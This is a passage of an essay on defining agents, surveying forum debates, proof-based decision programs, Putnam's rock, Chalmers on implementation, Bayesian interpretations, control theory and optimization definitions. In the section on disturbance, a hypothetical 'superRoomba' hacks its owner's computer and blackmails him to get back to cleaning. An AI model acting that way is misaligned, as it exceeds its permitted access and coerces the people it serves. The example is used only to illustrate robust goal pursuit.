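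This is nearly Salamon's own definition, but it adds that we should look inside the system for the comparison of alternatives. Like hers, it counts chess programs as decision-making agents and excludes simple thermostats.

SilasBarta was not persuaded. He took the laws of physics to be a network of counterfactuals, so he thought that what goes on in a planet had to correspond in some way to "multiple possible consequences". He thought the commenter must have a stronger sense of "evaluating" in mind, and he wanted to know what it was.

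### The tree and the person who has just died

The commenter who had pointed out that people are made of meat raised the same question in a different way. The definition's author told him that the meat clearly implements the right kind of computation, whereas a tree or a rock doesn't, and asked if he disputed that. He answered that he didn't really dispute it, but didn't know how to make the judgment precise. When we informally sort agents from non-agents, we use our own brains to interpret the systems, and we can't write down what our brains are doing.

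He offered the hard case of someone who dies in 3000 BC, too early for any doctor to revive them, and from then on affects the world no more than a tree does. Yet the dead person and the tree hardly have the same preferences, and the difference lies mainly in their internal structure. We can imagine circumstances in which the person recovers and resumes pursuing their goals. We can also imagine circumstances that would turn the tree into something that pursues goals, but far fewer of them. If the difference is one of degree, it is unclear where to draw the line.

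The definition's author replied that a dead person no longer runs the computation, but that until the brain decays someone could in theory retrieve the algorithm from it. So having a structure that would carry out a comparison is different from carrying one out. Neither a corpse nor a chess program stored on an unused disk is evaluating anything, so by the definition neither is an agent, though each contains most of what it would take to make one.

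That seems right, but it also excludes a sleeping person and a chess program waiting for its opponent to move, since neither is comparing alternatives. We could count a system as an agent if it *would* compare alternatives under certain conditions, but then we need to limit those conditions, or the tree would count as an agent again. The limit is easy enough to see in these examples, because the program needs only a move from its opponent, while somebody would have to rebuild the tree cell by cell. The commenters never stated this limit as a rule.

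### A program that proves what it could do

The judgment is much easier to make precise when the system is a program and we can read its text. A forum user gave a good example, cousin_it (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A program called world() calculates a payoff, and in the course of the calculation it calls a smaller program, agent(), which returns a number standing for an action. The smaller program can read the source code of both, so it has no missing information about its situation or about itself. It works like this:

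1. Search through all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
2. When the search ends, find the theorem with the largest U.
3. Return the A in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, agent() can return 1 to take only the opaque box or 2 to take both. The world program calls agent() once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to calculate the player's winnings. There are short proofs that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to $1,000, so agent() returns 1.

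The program returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false. In ordinary logic, any "if" statement with a false premise is true, so "If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000" is true. Why doesn't the program prove this statement and take both boxes as a result?

Suppose the program did find such a proof. It would return 2, because a billion is more than a million. The theorem's premise would then be true, so the payoff would have to be a billion dollars, but it would actually be $1,000. The axioms would have led to a falsehood, so as long as they are sound, the program never finds the bad theorem. One commenter wondered why the program couldn't go through this reasoning itself, conclude that it won't return 2, and so prove the bad theorem after all. He then worked out that the reasoning assumes the axioms are consistent, which the program can't prove from those axioms.

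A deterministic program with complete knowledge of its own code can examine an action that it logically cannot take. Its "coulds" are the actions in the theorems it has found, and its "woulds" are the payoffs in them. cousin_it calls the method completely impractical, and it also fails if one agent tries to use it to reason about another. Another commenter asked what the proofs add, when one could replace every call to agent() with a 1, then with a 2, and run the program each time. cousin_it admitted that they don't add much. But if the predictor consulted a differently written program that provably gives the same answer, only a proof search would detect the equivalence.

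The argument about the billion protects the program only from payoffs that are too high. A commenter described a world that gives 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a program that has somehow come to accept "action 1 gives 1" and "action 2 gives 5". The program takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise, that the program takes action 1, is false. The commenter was describing a program that estimates probabilities, and doubted that the problem could arise with proofs. A later post on the forum, from 2012, showed that it can if the program relies on a badly chosen proof searcher. Suppose the searcher looks for a proof of those two statements first. If there is one, the program will take action 2, which makes both statements true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then guarantees that the proof exists. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible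 Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats proof search as one of two ways to reason about logically impossible suppositions. The other uses causal graphs.

The misled program is a bad agent because its "woulds" are bad, but it still satisfies the inner-evaluation definition, since it compares two actions and takes the one with the higher figure. Whether its "woulds" are good or bad, anyone who reads the code can point to the line where the comparison happens, which is impossible with a pebble because it has no code.

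### Extracting an alternative and finding one

When Salamon published the full definition, SilasBarta asked what it would take to establish that a physical object has alternatives, and whether we must be able to extract them from it. He imagined somebody examining his brain and finding that "Silas considered making his post polite, but assigned it low utility". No existing technology could do that. If it only has to be possible in principle, he thought the pebble would qualify again.

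Another commenter said that possibility in principle was enough, and that this standard still excluded the pebble. SilasBarta disagreed, because someone who knows the laws of physics can extract the equivalent of alternatives and utilities from anything. For example, we know from chemistry that a substance would drop to a lower energy state, perhaps giving off heat, if a certain catalyst were present. The lower state is then an alternative that the substance tends to go to.

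At this point the commenter changed "extract" to "observe physical representations of", and SilasBarta accepted this version on condition that someone could spell it out. The commenter wrote that representations of the pebble's other paths "might exist in our minds once we decide to model the pebble", but that this is different from their existing in the pebble. He thought brain imaging was beginning to find representations of alternatives in people, as one can in chess computers, though claims about it are often exaggerated.

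A lock shows why the change of wording matters. A locksmith who takes a lock apart can work out what would happen if someone tried any given key, so the information can be extracted. But the lock contains no list of keys, and the locksmith did the working out. Likewise, the figure of 0.625 J·s for the uneven path of the pebble on the ice appeared on the paper of whoever calculated it, not in the pebble. A chess computer, by contrast, stores the score of a rejected move as a pattern of charge in its memory, and the pattern is there even if nobody looks.

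We still need to explain what makes a pattern of charge the score of a rejected move. An engineer reads the pattern as a number by applying a code, and under another code the same pattern might be a letter or a shade of green. If we may choose any code, perhaps we could read a game of chess in the pebble. One commenter wrote that trees and rocks exchange heat and electrons with their surroundings, and that "there is almost certainly a decompression you can run" that makes this exchange fit whatever pattern you are looking for.

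### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers had already had this argument about minds. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is about the simplest kind of computing machine, with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. If having a mind only required running the right program, a rock would have a mind. Putnam thought this was a good reason to give up the theory that minds are programs. If he was right, a rock would also run the programs of Drescher's creature and every other could/should/would agent.

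*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof using an automaton that switches back and forth between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, if only because radiation from outside keeps changing it slightly. If we call its conditions during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, we can define "a" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton does. To match a different automaton, we only need to group the seven conditions differently.

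Searle made a similar claim in less detail in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because somewhere in the wall is a pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might rule out walls, but he didn't think this would help. In his view, physics alone doesn't make anything a computation, because an observer has to treat the physical states as symbols.

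Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock only reproduces one history. To run a program, an object must be such that *if* it were in the state we call A, however it got there, it would go on to the state we call B. Putnam's grouping doesn't show that the rock meets this condition. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition with no label. Most automata also have states that don't come up on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

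Chalmers then showed that a rock can meet these objections if it has two parts. One goes through the same sequence whatever happens around it, like a clock, and the other stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. Each setting of the dial gives a new run of the clock, and the extra runs can supply the states that the actual run left out. He proved that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. He concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow one another without branching, whereas a person would have acted differently in different circumstances.

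### A rock as a light switch

Input makes the mapping much harder to fake. Take a push-button light switch with two states, off and on. A press changes the state, and if nobody presses the button the state stays as it was. Suppose a rock is warming in the sun by one degree a minute, and that tapping it counts as pressing the button. Somebody taps it just after 12:00 and again just after 12:02. With these labels the rock behaves like the switch:

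| Time | Rock | Label | Tapped in the next minute? | Switch would go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20°C | off | yes | on |
| 12:01 | 21°C | on | no | on |
| 12:02 | 22°C | on | yes | off |
| 12:03 | 23°C | off | no | off |
| 12:04 | 24°C | off | | |

Every label matches what the switch would have done. But if nobody had tapped the rock at 12:00, the switch would have stayed off. The rock would still have reached 21°C at 12:01, since a tap doesn't change its temperature, and 21°C has the label "on". If we change that label to "off", the mapping no longer fits what actually happened. No set of temperature labels fits both cases, because the rock reaches the same temperature with or without the tap, while the switch needs to end up in different states.

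*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* that an automaton leaves when it runs a program. The table is a trace of this kind, and it fits. But a trace isn't enough to make something an agent, because Salamon's definition requires the comparison to bring about the action. A film of a chess computer contains the same sequence of positions as the computer's run, but nothing in one frame brings about the next.

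Even the test with input has a loophole. Suppose each tap leaves a scratch that shows when the tap happened. Then no two histories leave the rock in the same condition, and we can label each condition with the state the switch would be in after the same taps. Chalmers proved a similar general result, that a system with a dial and a record of everything it has received runs every automaton with the same input-output behavior as its own.

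This standard gives some strange results. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero whatever number you give it with one that first works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If you add a dial and a record of inputs to the simple machine, it counts as running the prime-testing program too, though it never does any arithmetic. Similarly, a toy that always rolls to the right would count as Drescher's creature, which compares the fruit with the cliff and then goes right.

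Chalmers's solution was to require separate parts. He describes a program's state as a list of values, each of which must correspond to its own region of the physical object. For each value, a rule determines what it will be next from the current values and inputs. The regions must follow these rules for every combination of values and inputs, including combinations that never occur. (He calls this a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, which is unrelated to Salamon's CSA.) Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, had already stated the underlying principle that the object's causal structure has to mirror the program's formal structure. Few objects will mirror a complicated program in this way.

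### What a comparison looks like in matter

Chalmers was writing about minds, but his requirement meets much of SilasBarta's request. To find out whether Drescher's creature compares its payoffs, we look for a region L that holds the payoff of going left, a region R that holds the payoff of going right, and a third region that drives its legs. These labels are acceptable only if the legs would move toward the side with the larger value, whatever values L and R held. In the creature, L holds −100 and R holds 10. If someone changed L to 50, the creature would go left and walk off the cliff.

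The sliding pebble has no such regions. We can call its left half L and its right half R, but nothing we can do to L will make the pebble take the uneven path *because* that path now has the higher value. The toy that always rolls right also fails this test, whether or not it records its inputs.

A pair of scales meets the requirement, though it probably shouldn't. The beam goes down on the heavier side. If we call the weights "payoffs" and the movement of the beam an "action", the scales compare two alternatives and take the one with the higher payoff. Salamon allowed the payoffs to be entirely made up, so it is hard to see how her definition could exclude the scales. Most people would want to exclude them, because the weight in each pan isn't an estimate of what would happen if the beam tipped that way.

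Chalmers's account is a test for whether an object runs a given program. It also wasn't designed to identify which programs compare alternatives, so we still have to read the program and use our judgment, as the skeptic on the forum complained.

### The interpretation that keeps growing

SilasBarta rejected the idea that a rock is a computer. He argued that we have to keep adding to the interpretation to get any computation we like out of a random process. A model of the rock as a computer has to include everything in an ordinary model of the rock, plus a lot of extra data, so it is always longer. He accepted that a rock can be useful for a calculation with the same structure as a process inside it, such as heat flow.

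For example, to extend the mapping for the rock in the sun by another minute, we need a label for 25°C, and to choose it we first have to work out what state the switch would be in. After a thousand minutes we have a thousand labels, whereas a real switch needs only one rule about the position of its contacts, however long it runs. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a more recent forum post, makes the same argument about Turing machines. Somebody has to perform the computation elsewhere to construct the mapping, so it is misleading to say that the computation takes place in the rock.

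SilasBarta reconciled this belief with his claim that a pebble is an agent by explaining that "computer" and "agent" set different standards. A computer has to leave us with a much better idea of the answer than the rough one we had before using it. An agent, as he understood Salamon, only needs internal dynamics that somebody could in principle understand as a network of counterfactuals and preferences. He argued that the laws of physics already provide such a network, so a pebble qualifies as an agent.

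He is right that the interpretation of the pebble doesn't grow. The single sentence "It prefers to do what the laws of physics determine" covers the pebble's behavior even over a thousand years, so the part of his argument about ever-longer lists doesn't count against him.

The rest of it does. By his own reasoning, a model that calls the pebble an agent includes the whole physical model plus a preference, and the preference adds nothing, because we have to work out what the pebble will do before we know what it prefers. If it is misleading to credit the rock with a computation that we did ourselves, it is just as misleading to credit the pebble with alternatives and utilities that we worked out ourselves. He could avoid this conclusion only by insisting on his weak reading of "agent", on which a system is an agent if someone *could* describe it as one. But he had little reason to keep that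 reading once he had agreed that physical representations would settle the matter.

### Beliefs that have to add up

The scales had nothing that made their weights *about* the world. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) try to define when a physical state can count as a belief. They start with a machine that changes its state when it receives an input. An observer proposes an interpretation, which has a model of some hidden part of the world and a map that assigns a belief about that part, in the form of probabilities, to each state of the machine. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input takes the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes's rule gives for someone who held the old belief and received that input.

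One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 for each head and down by 1 for each tail. We can interpret it as trying to find out which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands tails 75% of the time. A count of zero means the two coins are equally likely. After one head, the probability of the heads-heavy coin should be 0.75, and after a second it should be 0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9. An observer who assigned 0.75 to a count of one and 0.8 to a count of two would violate Bayes' rule.

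The same counter is also consistent with a pair of coins that are biased 90% each way:

| Count | Belief in heads-heavy coin, 75% coins | Belief in heads-heavy coin, 90% coins |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Nothing in the counter favors one column over the other. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that we might choose between interpretations based on what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. The beliefs also don't have to be true. The interpretation would be just as consistent if the counter were connected to a doorbell.

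Consistency does rule out some interpretations. Suppose a finite machine is so noisy that any input might take it from any state to any other. Bayes's rule gives one new belief for each old belief and input, but the machine could land in any state, so every state must carry the same belief. The only consistent interpretations are then trivial ones, in which the machine's beliefs never change. This holds however small the probabilities are, as long as none of them is zero, so the requirement is a little too strict to be useful for real objects. Heat disturbs chess computers and brains as well as pebbles, and if it has any chance of taking them from any state to any other, they too have only trivial interpretations.

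A later version of the theory drops probabilities and considers only what is possible. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that if a system keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For example, suppose a thermostat takes a reading once a minute, and turns the heating on at 20°C and off at 23°C. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. Just after the thermostat has acted on a reading, we can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20, 21 or 22, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21, 22 or 23, because those are the only temperatures possible in each case.

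If the thermostat is "on", the room must be at 21, 22 or 23 after another minute of heating. If the sensor doesn't register 23, the room is at 21 or 22, and the belief that goes with "on" includes both. If the sensor registers 23, the thermostat turns the heating off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 23. The evidence would support more precise beliefs in both cases, but the theory lets a system forget things. The general proof makes the same check for every combination of system and environment from which things stay within the limits forever.

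The theorem applies to a doorstop too. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. The belief is roughly that the door is in one of the positions from which all will be well. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects one by one and whose beliefs depend on every new clue. Most systems of interest fall somewhere between the two, but Virgo and colleagues don't offer a way to measure where. They emphasize that the observer has already chosen what to treat as the system and as its goal.

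### Goals without a comparison

Beliefs alone don't give a system a reason to act. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, someone has to act on incomplete information about a changing situation and collect as much reward as possible over time. A machine counts as solving a POMDP if its states can be interpreted as consistent beliefs about the hidden situation and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the problem together an agent. The reward is only part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives it.

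Their worked example is a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. It updates the number by a fixed formula for each input, and gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. With the right interpretation, the number is the probability of one of two hidden situations, and the output is the optimal choice in a decision problem that Edward Sondik published and solved in 1978.

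So this machine qualifies as half of an agent, but it contains no comparison of alternatives. No region of it represents the payoff of the output it doesn't give. Sondik compared the alternatives when he worked out the solution, and the machine only checks a number against a threshold. By the forum commenter's definition, neither this machine nor the thermostat is an agent, even if we attribute beliefs about the room to the thermostat.

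Any deterministic machine can also be interpreted as meeting the two conditions. We can invent a hidden variable that always has the same value as the machine's own state, and interpret the machine as certain of that value. Its belief is always correct under the invented model, because the variable and the machine change according to the same rule. If we also assume that the machine's outputs don't affect the variable, and set a reward of 1 for whatever output the machine gives in each state and 0 for any other, then everything it does is optimal. The sliding pebble, for example, can be interpreted as believing in a second pebble that always moves exactly as it does, and as receiving a reward of 1 at every moment for matching that movement.

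This is the same one-or-zero utility function with a belief added. Consistency therefore can't rule out the pebble, and a test for agents has to require more than beliefs and actions that fit together. This doesn't refute Biehl and Virgo, whose definition applies to a system and a problem together and isn't meant to pick out the sensible problems. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same line of research, ignores internal states and interprets only externally observable behavior.

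## Testing whether the outcome survives disturbance

We can also tell agents from pebbles by disturbing a system's surroundings, but not its inside, and seeing whether it still gets the same result.

### The Roomba in mid-air

The idea came up in the comments on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, where someone remarked that a Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, would go on "cleaning" if you held it off the floor. A commenter contrasted it with an imaginary "superRoomba" that suspects somebody has picked it up, tests this with its inertial sensor, and then hacks into the owner's computer and blackmails him into putting it back.

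To compare the two, the commenter defined the "pressure" a machine applies to its surroundings as how fast their final state changes as the machine runs longer. Suppose an ordinary Roomba removes 2 grams of dirt a minute. In mid-air it removes none. On a trick floor that sheds 3 grams of dust for every minute of scrubbing, it makes the room dirtier by 1 gram a minute. The pressure therefore depends heavily on the trick. The superRoomba's pressure depends on it much less, because the machine eventually works out what has changed and finds another way to clean the floor.

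SilasBarta joined in and asked again what would then *not* be a could/should/would agent. The commenter answered that this criterion seemed to separate a superRoomba from a hydrogen atom or a pebble bouncing around the world. SilasBarta restated the criterion as the extent to which a mechanism "screens off environment disturbances from the final result".

Taken literally, that criterion includes a brick. A brick lying on the carpet removes 0 grams a minute however we interfere with it, so its pressure doesn't vary. The criterion has to require both that the system moves things toward some result and that interference makes little difference to that result.

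People can also fail this test. Another commenter imagined a proofreader hired to find misprints in an encyclopedia and email them in daily. The employer used a false name, never reads the emails and will never pay, so the proofreader achieves as little as the Roomba in mid-air. A reply said the two differ because the proofreader, if told the truth, would investigate and then change what he was doing, while nothing you told the Roomba would stop its wheels.

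### Purpose as feedback

Engineers had been thinking about this since the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

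Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a gun with a target-seeking torpedo. Someone may use a gun for a purpose, but hitting the target is not part of how the gun works. If the ship turns after the shot, the shell still goes where the gunner aimed. The torpedo turns too, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. The researchers called this negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, overcorrect again and swing further each time. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth.

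Their scheme excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl before the question of feedback arises, because only "active" behavior, in which the object supplies the energy, can be purposeful. The marble has only the energy it got from whoever pushed it up the side. A thermostat with its furnace is active, since the furnace burns fuel. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, which is a problem because a soaring hawk may well be heading for a particular place.

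The philosopher Ernest Nagel made no such demand about energy. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel looked for two properties. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it makes up for disturbances along the way. Nagel's standard example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90%. If you drink a lot, the kidneys remove more water, and if you sweat, the muscles release more into the blood.

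### Finding out what a system keeps steady

These tests require knowing which outcome to look for. One commenter wrote that his Roomba had a sensor for unusually dirty patches and went over them until the dirt was gone. But it couldn't detect whether the whole room was clean, and it stopped only when he switched it off or the battery ran down. He therefore thought the machine's own purpose was to remove heavy dirt, while cleaning the whole room was his purpose. To discover a machine's own purposes, he recommended either examining how it works or carrying out the "Test For The Controlled Variable".

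This test comes from a branch of psychology that treats behavior as a form of control. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that control systems control what they sense, and that they vary their actions to cancel disturbances to it. A system's reference signal is the value at which it holds what it senses, and Powers regarded "reference signal" as another name for the system's purpose.

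Suppose an open window would cool a room by 10 degrees if nothing resisted it, and a heater adds 9 degrees of warmth for every degree its sensor reads below the setting. If the room ends up e degrees too cold, then e = 10 − 9e, so e = 1 and the room cools by 1 degree instead of 10.

The test uses figures like these to infer what a system controls. We guess which variable it controls, calculate how far a disturbance should move that variable, then apply the disturbance and measure. If the variable moves much less than calculated, and the system's own actions account for the difference, the guess may be right. If it moves the full 10 degrees, the guess was wrong. Control is therefore a matter of degree. According to the reference site Principia Cybernetica Web, Powers's scheme has no sharp distinctions, only larger and smaller values.

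The test can distinguish purposes that look the same in ordinary conditions. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Wright said that the oxygen level varies with the sunlight, so someone watching a pond couldn't tell which of the two the plankton were following. Experiments with lamps can change the light alone, and the plankton follow the light. (Okasha suspects that the benefit of the behavior has more to do with avoiding predators.) SilasBarta's critics had complained that watching a pebble can't show whether it prefers a low action or a low top speed. With the plankton, an experiment can show which of two variables matters because the experimenter can change one without changing the other.

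The test also shows how a thermostat fails. If we hold a candle under its sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets colder. The thermostat controls only the temperature at its sensor, even though its owner cares about the temperature of the room.

### Target sets and basins

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* turns the test into a general definition. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition excludes the brick because the target set has to be smaller than the basin. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out.

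One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and at each step subtracts a small multiple of 4x(x² − 2), the slope of a function that is lowest where x² = 2. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, later steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote their data this way.

The essay's claim that this works whatever number we write in isn't quite true. If we write in −1, the program goes to −1.414, which also minimizes the function. With the essay's step size of 0.001, an estimate of 30 becomes about −78, then about 1,800, and keeps growing in magnitude. This is the overshooting that Rosenblueth and colleagues described. Trying only numbers between 1 and 10 would not reveal it.

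The definition deals well with SilasBarta's original examples. Flint points out that a satellite knocked into a new orbit stays there, and the same is true of a planet. The pebble sliding across frictionless ice will end up somewhere else if we nudge it sideways. Neither the planet nor the pebble has a target it returns to.

But SilasBarta only has to drop his pebble into a bowl.

Flint accepts this result and uses a ball in a valley as an example of an optimizing system. He was defining optimizing systems, not agents, which he treats as a smaller class. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, lists such cases under "attractors as boring optimization" and says that most attempted definitions would include them.

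### A spring that returns, and one that doesn't

The weight on a damped spring, which earlier raised the question of where belief ends and value begins, makes a good test case because we can calculate exactly what it will do. Its equation is

m x″ + c x′ + k(x − x_e) = 0,

where x is the weight's position, x′ its velocity, x″ its acceleration and x_e the place where it rests. The mass is m, c is the strength of the damper and k is the stiffness of the spring. Take m = 1 kg, c = 2 kg/s and k = 1 N/m. If we pull the weight 10 cm to one side and let go, its distance from x_e after t seconds is

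10(1 + t)e^(−t) cm.

The spring is 7.4 cm from its resting position after one second, 4.1 cm after two, 0.4 cm after five and less than a tenth of a millimeter after ten. It also returns when it starts 20 cm away or on the other side, so it has both plasticity and persistence.

Now suppose we move the anchor 5 cm to the right. This adds 5 cm to x_e, and the weight settles 5 cm from its old place and stays there. Nothing in the spring works to undo the change. A light but steady push of 0.05 N has the same effect, because the weight comes to rest where k(x − x_e) = 0.05. A marble in a bowl 10 cm deep does about as well:

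| Disturbance | Weight on the spring | Marble in the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Light tap | Returns | Returns |
| Flick at 2 m/s | Swings out 74 cm and returns | Leaves the bowl |
| Anchor or bowl moved 5 cm | Settles 5 cm away | Settles 5 cm away |
| Steady sideways push | Settles off center | Settles partway up the side |
| Peg in the way | Stops at the peg | Stops at the peg |

A rolling marble needs only about 1.2 m/s to get out. Both systems would pass if an experimenter tried only taps, and both would fail if the experimenter tried only pegs. The description of the result also matters. If the result is "the weight lies where the spring is relaxed" rather than a certain spot on the table, moving the anchor no longer makes the spring fail.

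Flint answers that robustness comes in degrees. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together can survive more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. The robot surely helps with barriers, but Flint also says that it adds new ways for the system to break. Changing one bit in its memory may disable it, while hardly any change so small would keep a ball from rolling downhill. If we counted every possible disturbance equally, the ball alone might count as more robust. We prefer the robot's robustness because we care more about barriers than flipped bits, and the definition gives no way to weigh one against the other.

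A system can compare alternatives and still fail the test. Drescher's creature weighs the fruit against the cliff and goes right, but if somebody replaces the fruit with wax every morning, it never eats. Okasha makes a related point about persistence, which he thinks hardly describes people. When one way fails, they sometimes try another and sometimes give up or want something else. A salmon may also swim toward a home stream that has dried up, so there is no result for it to reach.

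### More than one way to get there

Only gravity can bring the marble back, while the superRoomba can drive, hack or blackmail. So perhaps we should require different kinds of means. Nagel's plasticity is too weak a requirement, because a marble meets it by rolling down from any side of the bowl.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a series of such repairs. One requires at least two independent forces that restore the system to its goal, as the kidneys and muscles do for the water content of the blood. A pendulum coming to rest fails this test because only gravity restores it. With a steel bob and a magnet underneath, it has two restoring forces and passes, though nobody would say that the magnet gave it a goal. Requiring the two forces to work together would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood and coordinate no more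 than gravity and the magnet do.

Requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and correction doesn't help either. The pendulum is still a pendulum in Bedau's imagined version, where it hangs from a balloon by a rubber band over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature of the rubber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

An ordinary thermostat fails the requirement of varied means. If we cut off the gas, it keeps closing the same switch in a cold house. If we also wire an electric heater to the switch, it passes, although the thermostat itself hasn't changed. A stricter rule would require the second means to start *because* the first has failed. That excludes the magnet, which pulls whether or not gravity has failed, and the thermostat with two heaters that always come on together. A thermostat that turns on the electric heater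 only if the room is still cold after an hour would pass.

Bedau concluded that no amount of machinery is enough to make a system goal-directed, and that its behavior must also have value. The marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no one any good. If the same marble and bowl served as an organ of balance inside an animal, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though they moved in the same way. On this view, a thermostat has a goal as long as it keeps somebody warm. But it would then seem to lose that goal when the last tenant moved out, even though the thermostat itself had not changed and still switched the heating on and off as before.

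### A separate sensor

Nagel's last attempt was more promising than Bedau allowed. He required that the match between disturbance and correction come from how the system is built, not just from the laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the steam. If we unhitch the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replied that the same is true of a marble in a bowl if we smash the bowl, since nothing then pushes the marble back to the middle.

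But unlike the marble, the governor has a part that registers the engine's speed, and we can make that part register a false one. If we unhitch the arms and spin them by hand, they will cut off the steam as though the engine were racing, even if it has nearly stopped. The candle makes the thermostat register a false temperature in the same way. We can't get the bowl to push the marble left unless the marble is on the right-hand side, because the slope under the marble is what pushes it.

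The spring is a harder case because its equation looks just like a control system's. Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describes a control loop with two independent variables, the reference signal and the disturbance. In the spring's equation, x_e could be the reference signal, x − x_e the error and k the strength of the correction. But a thermostat's sensor is physically separate from the boiler, and we can cut the wire between them. In the spring, one force both measures the error and corrects it, so we can't make the measurement wrong without moving the weight or changing the spring.

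If we require an independent sensor, the thermostat passes and the spring and the marble fail. We could find the thermostat's sensor without opening the device, by carrying a candle around the house until its heat made the radiators go cold. Being able to fool the thermostat this way shows that it qualifies, because only something with a sensor can misread the room. This is consistent with the superRoomba being impressive for how hard it was to fool, since it detects tricks by checking one sensor against another.

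Okasha thinks that a system's behavior fits many different goals, and that the best hope for an objective account of its goal is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behavior. A thermostat's dial might count as a very simple state of this kind. Turning it a little gives the system a new target. Flint calls this property retargetability and finds it in robots but not in balls in valleys.

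The thermostat still isn't a could/should/would agent, because it never compares heating with not heating. To test for that comparison, we would have to change what the switch does, rather than just open windows, and see whether the thermostat's policy changed with it.

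## Testing whether behaviour would change if its effects changed

Suppose somebody replaces the boiler with an air conditioner, so that closing the thermostat's switch now cools the room. A person who wanted to be warm would soon stop closing the switch, but the thermostat would keep closing it whenever the room was cold, making the room colder.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. Under this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

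### Variables and the rules behind them

The definition relies on causal graphs like Pearl's and on interventions, which force a variable to take a chosen value. An arrow runs from A to B if changing A, with everything else held fixed, changes B. For example, rain and open umbrellas occur together, but handing out open umbrellas on a dry day doesn't bring rain, so no arrow runs from umbrellas to rain.

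Kenton and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square it ends up in (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U), with arrows from D to X and from X to U.

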